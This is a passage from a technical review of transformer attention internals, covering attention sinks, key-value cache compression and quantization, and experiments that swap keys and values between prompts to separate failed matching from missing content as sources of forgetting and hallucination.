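Many heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text, which is often a marker that the software adds to every prompt. Researchers call a token like this an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Oskin also counted newlines and other tokens that attract a lot of attention as sinks, and found that sinks received 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B.

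The usual explanation, according to a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sink in Transformers*, is that softmax weights must add up to one even when no key is relevant. A position with a value near zero can absorb this weight harmlessly. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out the consequence. If the sink is position 0 and its value is approximately zero, the head's read-out is

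o_i ≈ (1 − a_i0) Σ ã_ij v_j

where the sum runs over the other positions and ã_ij are their weights, rescaled to add up to one. A head that gives the sink 95% of its attention thus returns 5% of what it would have returned without it.

A sink also makes a head's output depend on how good the match was. Suppose the example with scores of 3, 1 and 0 gains a fourth position, with a score of 2 and a value of (0, 0). The read-out becomes (0.644, 0.119). If the original three scores each fall by 10, the read-out is almost exactly zero, whereas without the sink it would not change. Later layers could therefore treat a small read-out as a rough sign of a poor match. The sign is only rough because the sink's score also varies with the query.

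Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the tokens they plotted, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

Interventions support the idea that heads use sinks to avoid writing anything. Oskin redistributed the attention that heads gave to sinks, spreading it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers tested, this damaged predictions more than switching the heads off. Barbero and colleagues trained small models in which the start marker always came first, then removed it at test time. The share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to almost zero, and prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whichever token came first as the sink and predicted text about equally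 well, so the particular token doesn't seem to matter.

One argument is that attention sinks keep a model from mixing information between tokens too much. In a test on Gemma 7B, the effect of changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt spread much further through the model's internal vectors when the prompt had no start marker.

A high weight on a sink doesn't always mean that the head retrieves nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that suppress an update from sinks that broadcast the same content to many positions. They prove that if a head gives a sink at least 1 − ε of its weight and its output is no longer than δ, the sink's value satisfies

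‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max)/(1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V_max = 1, the sink's value can be no longer than 0.16. If a heavily attended sink has a value of ordinary length, the head must be writing something.

Fesser and colleagues found both suppressing and broadcasting sinks in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. For suppressing sinks, setting the sink's value to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted the model's representations. The attention pattern was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the content. Removing the contribution of broadcasting sinks did affect the representations.

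The evidence for broadcasting in models that process language is less direct. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) treats the sink's value as a shared bias that a head adds to all its outputs. Rotating the outputs of other tokens towards that value improved performance, which suggests that the value contains something useful.

A head can also be inactive without a sink. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of finding inactive heads in 14 language models. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy on a multiple-choice test within one percentage point of the original. Measuring the length of a head's output identified these heads most reliably. Measuring attention to the first token missed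 some, because a head can also be inactive when it spreads its attention over several short values.

Attention sinks are the most common case of high attention with almost no content, and they usually produce almost no update. This counts against the conjecture by Dinh and colleagues that a match without content is itself a hallucination. But a head usually attends to a sink because no other token matches its query, so sinks don't show what happens when the correct output depends on the missing content. Su and colleagues list hallucination among the problems that sinks can make worse. If a sink draws attention away from a token that contains the answer, the error would be a failed match under the two-stage account.

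### Content that comes later in the text

Suppose a prompt contains "Anna has a locker. Its code is 4172." The causal mask prevents the value at "Anna" from including the code, which comes later. A query for Anna's code may match the key at "Anna" perfectly and still not retrieve the number. To answer, the model has to match the later token "4172", whose key can include information about Anna.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its values are the same in every text that begins with that token. This makes it a dependable attention sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that a sink formed at the first position within two layers even without the start marker, and describes the resulting vector as semantically empty.

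The positions in a question also gather content, and retrieval can fail if they do so before the relevant passage is visible to them. Oskin planted passages in long documents, each linking a name to a seven-digit code, and asked Mistral-7B for one of the codes. He controlled which positions in the question could attend to the relevant passage. With three competing passages, the model retrieved the code in 75 of 81 tests when the passage became visible one position before the name in the question. It never retrieved the code when the passage became visible one position after the name, even though the passage was available throughout the answer.

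In a related test, the passage became visible only after the model had written the name. The passage then received 5% to 8% of the attention it would have received if it had been visible from the start, and the model retrieved one code in 81 attempts. After Oskin made the model process the question again with the passage present, it retrieved all 81. The passage's content was intact in both conditions. The question's tokens seem to have lacked information they should have picked up from the passage, and without that information, later queries matched the passage poorly.

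### Content that a later layer computes

A head in layer 10 computes its values from what the first nine layers have written at each position. It can't read anything layer 20 adds there, even if the token came much earlier in the text.

When a word is split into several tokens, its meaning takes a few layers to build up. Oskin compared vector similarities in Mistral-7B with people's ratings of how related pairs of words are. For single-token words, the correlation was already 0.63 in the initial embeddings. For multi-token words it was only 0.15 there, but it reached 0.59 in the residual stream at the word's last token around layers 5 and 6. A head in layer 1 could therefore attend to the right word and still read a value that contains little of its meaning.

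Two-hop questions may fail for a similar reason. To complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then find his spouse. If it identifies him in a late layer, the layers that could have looked up his spouse may already have run. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this with back-patching, which saves the residual stream at one position in a late layer, then runs the same prompt again with the saved vector inserted at that position in an earlier layer. The remaining layers can then use information that originally arrived too late.

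Back-patching at the end of the first hop ("the performer of 'Imagine'") or at the end of the whole prompt produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that models had answered wrongly, depending on the model and the position. Llama 3 70B improved on 57% at the first position and 58% at the second. These rates are generous, because a question counted as a success if any combination of layers worked. They still suggest that many models had the necessary knowledge but computed an intermediate result too late to use it.

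The experiment doesn't isolate the content stage, because an earlier copy of "John Lennon" could improve the value that later tokens read, a query, or the input to a feed-forward block. When the facts are in the prompt, the intermediate result can serve as a cue, as "Alice" did in Kale and colleagues' experiments.

Writing the intermediate result down avoids the problem, because a generated word enters the model at the first layer and every later layer can use it. Oskin asked models for codes by describing the thing each code belonged to, using words that weren't in the relevant passage. When the passage was about 32,000 tokens back, Mistral-7B answered 9 of 81 questions correctly, and 56 when it had to name the thing described first. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 13 to 61 with passages about 128,000 tokens back. The test doesn't establish that timing was the cause, since even without this step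 both models were much better at resolving descriptions when the passage was nearby.

A model also makes some connections between passages only while generating its answer. In another of Oskin's tests, one passage referred to a second that held the answer. Even when the model had processed the document with full attention, the first passage's keys and values contained nothing usable about the second.

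### Evicted entries and altered values

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the key-value cache for a 32,000-token text takes up 896 MiB, as Gupta and Li (2026) calculate in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache*. Developers save space by deleting ("evicting") entries or storing them with less precision.

Evicting a token from the cache usually deletes its key along with its value. The result is the same as if the prompt had never mentioned the target, so eviction isn't a case where only the content is missing.

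Evicting tokens can still hurt performance. In *More Value per Key*, Elata, Lamprecht and colleagues (2026) tested two eviction methods on RULER, a set of long-text tasks. One kept recent tokens and the sinks, and the other kept tokens that had received a lot of attention. Both could keep 4,096 tokens, but they scored below 50% on texts of 8,000 tokens and did worse on longer ones.

To isolate the content stage, researchers must change the values and keep the keys. Oskin did this for the distant tokens in one document of about 8,000 tokens. The table gives the increase in prediction loss and the corresponding perplexity.

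| Distant values | Increase in loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 6.8 |
| Replaced with a code for the word alone | 0.44 | 10.6 |
| Set to zero | 0.82 | 15.5 |
| Replaced with codes for the wrong words | 2.8 to 3.1 | 112 to 151 |

Wrong content did far more damage than absent content, as expected from the three-item example. The keys were intact in every row, so the matches in any one layer should have been roughly as good as before. However, altered values can change the queries in later layers.

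Oskin also replaced the values of planted passages with approximations calculated outside the model. Between 70% and 99% of the attention on distant text still went to the right passage, yet the model retrieved none of the 16 codes. This is probably the clearest example in a language model of attention matching correctly without usable content. The test recorded only whether the model gave the right code, so we can't tell whether it invented others. In Llama-3.1-8B, synthetic values raised the average loss by only 0.017, so the problem would hardly have shown up in an ordinary measure of prediction.

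When Oskin ran each passage through the model on its own and used the resulting keys and values, the model retrieved every code, even from documents of a million tokens. The values didn't need to come from the original pass through the document, so the content the model needed was evidently local to the passage.

### Lower precision in keys and values

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 levels, and two bits allow only four. If keys and values do different jobs, losing precision in one might do more harm than losing it in the other.

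*D-Quant* (2026) gives a reason to expect keys to be more fragile than values. An error in a key changes the attention score, and the softmax can amplify that change. For example, an error that raises one item's score by 1 multiplies that item's weight relative to every other by about 2.7. An error in a value enters after the softmax, and the attention weight scales it down. Errors in several values can also partly cancel.

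Early comparisons agreed that reducing the precision of keys does more harm than reducing the precision of values. In *More for Keys, Less for Values*, Hariri, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report 75.2% accuracy with four-bit keys and two-bit values, but 54.7% with two-bit keys and four-bit values. *Block-GTQ* (2026) tested keys and values separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reducing the keys from three bits to two lowered the score on a test of finding planted facts by 25.06 points, while the same reduction in the values lowered it by 2.05 points.

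However, storing keys and values with the same number of bits doesn't cause equal errors. In Hariri and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1-8B with two bits, the mean squared error was 6.0 for keys and 0.19 for values, partly because the keys contain larger numbers. The accuracy results therefore compare badly damaged keys with lightly damaged values. *RateQuant* (2026) found that the best split between keys and values also depends on the average number of bits available. With an average of 2.5 bits, the best split was 2.85 for keys and 2.15 for values, but with an average of 4 bits it was almost equal.

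Gupta and Li tried to separate the role of keys from the method of rounding them. A simple method uses one scale for all the entries in a token's key. Suppose one entry is 21 and another is 1. If four-bit storage allows whole multiples of the scale from −7 to 7, the scale has to be 3, and the 1 is rounded to 0. An alternative groups the same entry across 32 tokens and gives each group its own scale, so a large entry no longer causes small entries in the same key to be rounded to 0.

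They tested this in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. They quantized only the small model's cache and measured how many of its tokens the larger model accepted. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of assigning the extra bits to keys instead of values. The last row is for retrieving codes planted in texts of 16,000 tokens.

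| Test | One scale per token | Separate scales for each key entry |
|---|---|---|
| Six pairs of models, 8 and 4 bits | 10.87 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 8 and 4 bits | 28.70 | −0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 4 and 2 bits | 15.05 | −3.66 |
| Qwen2.5 retrieval, 4 and 2 bits | 81.25 | 16.15 |

Most of the apparent fragility of keys came from the rounding method. The advantage remained in the retrieval test, which depends most on finding one particular item. The settings compared in the first row also differed in other ways, but in the Qwen2.5 tests only the method for the keys changed.

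Gupta and Li also added random noise to one store at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, in proportion to the typical size of its entries. The model's most likely next token matched the undisturbed model's 61.7% of the time with noisy keys and 99.2% of the time with noisy values. This looks like a real difference between the two stages, but a few very large key entries could raise the average size and make the noise too strong for the rest. Gupta and Li did not measure these outliers directly.

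These studies mostly report total accuracy or agreement, not the kinds of errors the models made, so we can't tell from them whether imprecise keys cause something like forgetting and imprecise values something like hallucination.

### Fewer keys than values

Other kinds of compression do more harm when applied to values than to keys. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reconstructed half of the key heads in Llama 3.1-8B from the remaining heads, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 1.97 points. Accuracy fell by 4.30 points when half of the value heads were reconstructed instead, and by 6.73 points when both were. During training, different heads' key projections had become much more alike than their value projections, so each head's values held more information that could not be reconstructed from the other heads.

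Some designs exploit this redundancy from the start. In many current models, several query heads share one key head and one value head. Elata and colleagues let the numbers of key and value heads differ, and trained versions of a model with 360 million parameters and 16 query heads. A version with one key head and eight value heads performed nearly as well as one with eight of each, with a little over half the cache. It also outperformed a version with four of each, which had a similar number of parameters.

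One set of keys can serve many searches because every query head still has its own query. But the comparison didn't include a model with eight key heads and one value head, so it alone doesn't show that values need the capacity more than keys. Elata and colleagues cite earlier work on a model called Sigma, in which it was better to reduce keys than values.

They also converted existing models by merging key heads and retraining briefly. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which went from two key heads to one, kept 96.3% of its score on RULER. Its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 67.8% to 64.4%, and in a similar conversion of Llama 3.2-1B, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 58.3%. Their largest trained models had about 1.5 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether larger models would work well with so few keys.

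### One vector for both

A model can also use one vector as both key and value. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) studies attention with K = V and separate queries. *Keyless Attention* (2026) has no keys. It converts the query into a form it can compare directly with the values, and caches only the values.

Both designs still match first and read afterwards, but a key can no longer store something that isn't in the value. In an induction circuit, the key at "table" can contain "cat" while the value contains "table". With a single vector, "cat" would take up room in the content, and the output matrix would have to filter it out. Miller and colleagues' earlier question-answering system did much worse when it had to use one vector as both key and value, although it was a different kind of network.

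*Keyless Attention* justifies its design by claiming that human memory doesn't store keys. Gershman and colleagues propose that it does, so the comparison with the brain doesn't settle which design is better.

DeepSeek's models use a less extreme form of sharing. Elata and colleagues describe the models' multi-head latent attention as having a "shared latent KV", meaning that the cache holds one compressed vector per token for both keys and values. Each head derives its key and value from this vector using different matrices, apart from a small part of the key that encodes position. A head can therefore still match on one feature and read another. But if compression loses a feature, it may be missing from both the key and the value, so a single storage fault could cause failures in both matching and content.

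## Exchanging keys and values between prompts

Damaging keys or values shows how much a model depends on each. Swapping in intact ones from another prompt can also show what each contributes, because the model may then give the other prompt's answer. Dinh and colleagues used such swaps to test their claim that keys index memories and values hold the content.

The researchers took prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements, and paired each factual prompt with every counterfactual prompt that had the same number of tokens, a similar structure and a different answer. For example, the original prompt might be "The capital of France is" and the donor, which supplies the replacement vectors, might be "The capital of Japan is". They ran the original prompt with the donor's keys, the donor's values or both. They swapped vectors only while the model processed the prompt, and the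 model returned to its own projections once it had generated a token.

They then checked whether the first word of the output matched the original prompt's answer ("Paris") or the donor's ("Tokyo"), and counted the donor's answer as a hallucination. They also recorded changes in the output scores and in perplexity. The paper mentions six models but lists seven: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and GPT-NeoX.

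With the donor's values, models gave the donor's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) of cases. Perplexity hardly rose, which Dinh and colleagues take as evidence that the exchange cleanly replaced one piece of knowledge with another. With both the donor's keys and values, every model always gave the donor's answer. With only the donor's keys, models did not switch to the donor's answer, but they gave the original answer in only about 30% to 40% of cases. Dinh and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, because the model failed to retrieve content that was still there.

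These results look like strong support for the two-stage account. But the design of the experiment settles much of the outcome in advance.

### Three parts of a change

Consider one head, and keep its queries fixed. Let A be its matrix of attention weights and V its values in the original run. Let A′ be the weights that the same queries produce with the donor's keys, and V′ the donor's values. The change in the read-out when both are exchanged is

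A′V′ − AV = (A′ − A)V + A(V′ − V) + (A′ − A)(V′ − V)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. Exchanging only the keys changes the output by (A′ − A)V, because the head reads the original values with different attention weights. Exchanging only the values changes it by A(V′ − V), because the weights stay fixed. The product (A′ − A)(V′ − V) is an interaction that appears only when both change. Measuring it requires four runs: no exchange, keys only, values only, and both.

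The interaction can be as large as the other terms. Suppose the relevant word is at position 1 in the original prompt and position 2 in the donor prompt. The first entry of the read-out represents the original prompt's answer, and the second represents the donor's.

| Exchange | Weights | Values | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.1 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
| Keys | 0.1, 0.9 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
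| Values | 0.9, 0.1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Both | 0.1, 0.9 | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) |

Exchanging the keys changes the read-out by (−0.8, 0), and exchanging the values changes it by (−0.9, 0.1). If these effects were additive, exchanging both would change it by (−1.7, 0.1), but the actual change is (−0.9, 0.9). The difference of (0.8, 0.8) is the interaction between the two exchanges. The donor's answer appears at full strength in the read-out only when the head has both the donor's values and attention weights that point to it.

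If the relevant word is at position 1 in both prompts, the donor's keys might leave the attention weights unchanged. A′ − A is then zero, and exchanging the values alone has the same effect as exchanging both keys and values. The effect of exchanging values therefore depends on how well the two prompts line up, as well as on what the values contain.

### Why exchanging both guarantees the donor's answer

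Dinh and colleagues attribute the 100% result to a search among the donor's keys that leads to the donor's memories. They don't specify in their description which layers' keys and values they exchanged. If they exchanged them in every layer, and both prompts end in the same token, the result follows from the architecture without any assumption about memory.

Follow the last position, where the model predicts the next word:

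1. Before the first layer, its residual stream depends only on the token there and its position. Both prompts end in "is" and have the same length, so the stream is the same as in the donor's own run.
2. The first layer computes its query from this stream, so the query is the same too. The keys and values come from the donor. The attention weights and the read-out must therefore equal those in the donor's run.
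3. At this position, the feed-forward block receives the same input as in the donor's run and produces the same output.
4. The stream that enters the second layer is thus identical to the donor's, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

The scores for the next token must then exactly match those the model gives for the donor prompt. A network with random weights would also pass this test. The guarantee covers only the first token, so if the answer word has several tokens, the later ones could still differ.

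If the prompts end in different tokens, the match is no longer exact. But all the keys and values that the last position reads from earlier positions still come from the donor, so the word "France" can't influence the prediction. The original prompt contributes only its last token. A 100% result would have been remarkable if the researchers had exchanged keys and values in only one layer, because the other layers could still have carried "France" to the last position.

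With a complete exchange, the score equals the model's ordinary accuracy on the donor prompts. A score of 100% in every model therefore suggests that the researchers kept only prompts the models already answered correctly, or used the models' own answers as labels.

Dinh and colleagues did not exchange queries separately because they regard this as equivalent to exchanging both keys and values. The two are equivalent for a single read-out, since both combine one prompt's queries with the other's keys and values. They are not equivalent over several layers, because each read-out is added to a residual stream and the two procedures start from different streams. In the argument above, exchanging keys and values makes the last position's queries become the donor's own, whereas inserting queries saved from the original run into the donor's run would keep them different from the donor's.

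### What the separate exchanges show

Exchanging all the keys or all the values also limits the possible answers. The table assumes that each exchange covers every layer, and it leaves out the last token itself.

| Exchange | Content that can reach the last position | What the other prompt can still influence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Donor's | Nothing | Donor's answer in 100% |
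| Values | Donor's | The original can influence the weights | Donor's answer in 50% to 90% |
| Keys | Original's | The donor can influence the weights | Original answer in about 30% to 40% |

With the donor's values, the last position can't get "France" from anywhere. The original prompt affects only how much of each donor value that position receives, so models unsurprisingly stopped answering "Paris". Answering "Tokyo" requires attention weights computed from one prompt to select useful content from another, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. This happened in at least half the cases, which is evidence that models can reuse a pattern of attention with different content.

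The difference between OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 may reflect how well this reuse works in each model. OLMo 2 and GPT-NeoX had the lowest rates of donor answers and were the only models in which the average change in output scores was not positive. Adding the donor's keys raised the rate of donor answers by 50 percentage points in OLMo 2 and 10 in Qwen2.5. Since the donor's keys alone didn't produce the donor's answers, they must have mattered in combination with its values. But we can't equate these differences with the interaction term, because accuracy depends only on which word came first, and effects don't add up across layers.

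When only the keys change, all the content still comes from the original prompt, so the word "Tokyo" has no obvious way to reach the output. Dinh and colleagues conclude that exchanging keys causes forgetting and not hallucination, but they defined hallucination as giving the donor prompt's answer, which this condition could hardly produce.

That leaves 60% to 70% of the outputs unclassified. A model would count as having forgotten whether it answered "Lyon", "a" or "unknown". If many of these outputs were false but plausible, a failed match would have produced hallucination in the ordinary sense. The size of the effect is also uncertain without the models' accuracy on the original prompts. If that accuracy was 100%, as the donor results suggest it might have been, the fall was large.

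Exchanging keys does not always make the match fail, either. If the query at the last position in "The capital of France is" matches countries in general, the key from "Japan" might match about as well as the key from "France" did. The new key is at the same position as the old one, so the head would still read the original value there and the model would answer "Paris". Such cases may explain the correct answers that remained. Separating successful matches from failed ones would have required measuring the attention weights.

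Queries and keys from the same prompt often worked with another prompt's values, but queries from one prompt and keys from another worked less well, even with the original values. This may be because a prompt's queries and keys share details that other prompts lack. Oh and Demberg's experiment with binding IDs also suggests this, since shifting the IDs in both queries and keys largely preserved the match. The CounterFact results support a distinction between changing the match and changing the content, but not the claim that each produces its own type of error.

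### Wrong content and absent content

Exchanging values gives the model wrong content rather than no content, so it can't test the conjecture about a match without content. The donor's values are complete and come from a prompt that the model can answer.

"Tokyo" is a correct answer to the donor prompt's question, so the output isn't an invention either. It is wrong only because the researchers compare it with a prompt whose values they removed.

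CounterFact prompts don't contain the answers, so the value at "France" might already carry "Paris", or it might carry only the identity of the country, which a later feed-forward block uses to look up the capital. In the second case, exchanging the values makes the model look up Japan instead and retrieve the correct capital, without changing the facts stored in its parameters.

A test of absent content should therefore use a fact that appears only in the prompt, such as "Anna's locker code is 4172". Researchers could fix the attention weights at those from an ordinary run, so that the match can't change, and then replace the values at the code with their average over many prompts with different codes. The average would keep what these values have in common, perhaps that a four-digit code belongs here, but not the particular digits. Setting the values to zero would remove more, but might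 disrupt the model for reasons other than the missing code.

The same experiment would need several comparisons:

- values from a prompt with a different code, to separate wrong content from absent content;
- equally large changes to values at irrelevant words, to estimate general damage;
- intact values with the code's attention scores set to minus infinity, to represent a failed match.

The researchers would also have to remove copies of the code that earlier layers had moved to other positions. Then they could count correct codes, donor codes, invented codes, refusals and incoherent answers. If the conjecture is right, the model should invent codes more often when the values are averaged than when the match fails.

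The arithmetic of attention gives some reason to expect the opposite. In the three-item example, setting the target's value to zero leaves the other contributions unchanged, whereas masking the target multiplies them by about 6.4. Irrelevant content can therefore have far more influence when the match fails than when the target's content is missing. The exchanges between CounterFact prompts don't settle whether the rest of the model turns that influence into a confident answer.

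### Changing the match and the copied word

Finer interventions avoid some of these problems. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, studied models that had read pairs such as "Anna Oslo" and "Ben Rome" and then had to predict what follows a later "Anna". Many of the models were hybrids, and some of these had layers that attend only to a few recent tokens in place of recurrent layers. They divided the induction circuit into three operations. Carrying puts "Anna" into the key at "Oslo", matching selects that key, and copying transmits the value.

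To test matching, the researchers ran a second prompt that kept the cities in place but swapped the names that served as their addresses, so that "Ben" came before "Oslo" and "Anna" before "Rome". They then copied the output at the final "Anna" from the second run into the first and measured how much this reduced the lead of "Oslo" over "Rome".

To test copying, they replaced the cities and kept the queries, keys and attention weights fixed. This isolates the effect of content much better than exchanging values throughout a model, because the match can't shift in response. In all eight combinations of model, training run and attention layer they compared, the head with the largest effect on matching also had the largest effect on copying. That head did not always give the relevant city the most attention, so choosing a head by attention weights alone would sometimes have picked the wrong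 one.

The two operations can thus occur in the same head but respond to different interventions. Cheng and colleagues showed this by damaging the carrying step, which left the position of "Oslo" without information about "Anna". They then restored either the undamaged key or the undamaged value at that position. The table shows how much the right answer's average lead over the wrong one fell after the damage and recovered after each restoration.

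| Model | Lead lost | Regained with the key | Regained with the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small two-layer model | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79 million parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | At most 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 |

This is better evidence of a failed match with intact content than the exchange of keys between CounterFact prompts. The damage could have affected both the key and the value, but repairing the key was almost enough to undo it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the result comes from 200 pairs of prompts. In a hybrid with 318 million parameters, restoring the keys in two layers recovered 83% of the loss, so some of the damage there may have acted through something other than those keys.

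### A failed match with a definite wrong answer

Cheng and colleagues also exchanged keys and values among competing records. They trained small models to find the colour linked to an adjective, then adapted only the adjectives' embeddings so that words of similar meaning would match. A query for "pleasant" could then retrieve a record for "wonderful". Records therefore competed when a prompt contained both the exact adjective and similar ones linked to a different colour.

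In prompts with 16 records, one record contained the queried adjective, and the other 15 were rivals that shared a wrong answer. The researchers compared rivals from the query's category with rivals from another category, then exchanged the rivals' keys or values between the two kinds of prompt.

| Rivals in the prompt | Exchange at the rivals | Right answer | Rivals' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | None | 20.8% | 78.8% |
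| Same category | Keys from the other category | 100% | 0% |
| Same category | Values from the other category | 21.0% | 78.6% |
| Other category | Keys from the same category | 21.1% | 78.5% |
| Other category | Values from the same category | 100% | 0% |

The keys caused the errors. Moving them into a prompt without conflict produced the same failure, and removing them from a prompt with conflict prevented it. Exchanging the values was a weaker test, because the rivals in both kinds of prompt evidently carried the same wrong answer. This test rules out an effect of other information in the values, such as the category, but does not compare right content with wrong.

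The 78.5% in the fourth row is the most important result for the account of hallucination. The researchers changed only the keys, so the correct colour was still available in the prompt, yet the models gave a specific, plausible and false answer in most cases. Exchanging keys between CounterFact prompts gave the model no comparable rival answer to select, because each of those prompts contains only one subject. The type of error therefore depends on what else is in the prompt, even when the fault lies entirely in the match. However, these are tiny models on an artificial task, and accuracy varied considerably across the three training runs.

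The adaptation also showed that matching depends on queries and keys together. Before adaptation, the model answered 36.1% of the questions about similar words correctly. Inserting keys from the adapted model raised this to 50.6%, inserting the query raised it to 62.0%, and inserting both raised it to 100%. Inserting values had no effect.

In a separate test, two records shared a category, and only a person's name earlier in each record could distinguish them. Blocking the path that carried the name to the answer reduced accuracy to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Restoring the undamaged key raised accuracy to 100%, while restoring the undamaged value left it between 48.6% and 50.3%.

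Matching and content are harder to separate when one lookup depends on another. Cheng and colleagues trained a four-layer model on chains such as "Anna, Oslo, Norway", in which it had to retrieve "Oslo" before it could find "Norway". They changed the first link in a second prompt and copied the result of that prompt's first lookup into the original. The model then gave the other chain's endpoint in 91.2% of cases. The value read by one layer had become part of the query in a later one. Exchanging values in every layer can therefore change later matches too, unless the researchers also hold the attention weights fixed.

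### The joint effect in a single layer

*Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives* (Huang, Chlon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing keys and values in one layer at a time while keeping that layer's query fixed. The paper derived the same three-part decomposition and tested whether the interaction matters for a model's output.

The researchers used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to retrieve a label, A or B, for a named item. In the other, it had to judge the sentiment of a review after seeing labelled examples. The donor prompts flipped the labels and, in the retrieval task, also moved the items' names around. For each of eight short spans in a prompt, the researchers exchanged the keys, the values or both, and let the rest of the model run. They did this for 32 pairs of prompts in each of six combinations of model,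 layer and task, which gave 4,608 altered runs.

The researchers measured the change in the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for A and B. To predict this change, they calculated the exact change in the layer's attention output and multiplied it by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in that output moves the margin. One prediction added the separate effects of keys and values, and the other also included their interaction. The table gives the average error of each prediction for four of the six combinations.

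| Model and layer | Task | Separate effects only | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, layer 18 | Retrieval | 0.0010 | 0.000004 |
| 1.5 billion, layer 14 | Retrieval | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5 billion, layer 21 | Retrieval | 0.1079 | 0.0078 |
| 1.5 billion, layer 21 | Sentiment | 0.1096 | 0.0045 |

Leaving out the interaction made the average error more than nine times larger in all six combinations. In both tests at layer 21, adding the separate effects was less accurate than predicting no change. The interaction calculated from a single layer also closely matched the one measured from the four runs, with correlations of at least 0.997.

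The interaction matters most for large changes. Suppose the researchers move the keys and values only a fraction α of the way towards the donor's. The interaction is then approximately

α² Σ a_j (d_j − d̄)(v′_j − v_j)

Here a_j is the original attention weight, d_j is the change in the score at position j for a full exchange, and d̄ is the attention-weighted average of those changes. The sum is large when the positions that gain attention are also those whose values change. Because of the factor α², a change one tenth the size produces about a hundredth of the interaction, while the separate effects shrink to about a tenth. The effects of small edits to keys and values are therefore nearly additive, but those of complete exchanges, like the ones Dinh and colleagues made, may not be.

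This limits what researchers can conclude from exchanging only the keys or only the values. If changing the values has little effect, the content may still matter under different attention weights, as in the two-position example. There is also no unique way to divide a joint effect between keys and values. Researchers can report the separate effects and the interaction, or state whether they changed the keys or the values first.

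The evidence comes from one family of models. The margin can be predicted well even when a model retrieves poorly: the smaller model answered 46.9% of the retrieval questions correctly, no better than guessing between two labels, while the larger one answered 96.9% correctly. The donors again supplied wrong labels in place of right ones. Because the margin compares only A with B, a run in which the model invented a third label or declined to answer would still have counted as a shift between the two.

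## Failed recall and hallucination of facts stored in the weights

Complaints that a language model forgets or hallucinates are usually about facts it has to recall from its weights, such as a birthplace or a date. Exchanging values between CounterFact prompts changed answers of this kind but didn't show where the facts came from. The model usually has to assemble such a fact before attention can read it.

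### From a name to an answer

Consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Mor Geva, who had earlier described feed-forward blocks as key-value memories, worked with other researchers to trace how models complete such sentences in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar process in two Gemma 2 models. It has three steps:

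1. Early attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token.
2. Feed-forward blocks respond to the name and add what the model associates with it, such as "Rome", "Italy" and "ancient", to the residual stream at that token.
3. In later layers, heads at the end of the prompt attend to the name and copy the relevant attribute to the last position.

The causal mask keeps "is in the country of" from influencing the second step, so the model gathers attributes of the Colosseum before that phrase can indicate which one is needed.

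Geva and her co-authors tested whether the later heads select attributes by looking at cases where attention's output ranked the right attribute first among all words. In the residual stream at the name, the same attribute had an average rank of about 1,000, so the heads had picked it out from many others. The researchers also replaced the stream at the name with a version from an early layer, before the feed-forward blocks had added much. This reduced successful extraction by up to 50%, so the added attributes matter, but at least half of the extractions still succeeded without them.

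Under the two-stage account, recalling a fact takes two lookups. First, the name acts as a query against the trained keys of the feed-forward blocks. Then an attention head's query has to match the key at the name and read the value there. If the first match fails, the second lookup reaches the right position but returns no useful content, even though the weights contain the fact. The same error would count as forgetting at the first lookup, where a stored fact isn't matched, and as hallucination at the second, where the match succeeds without the content.

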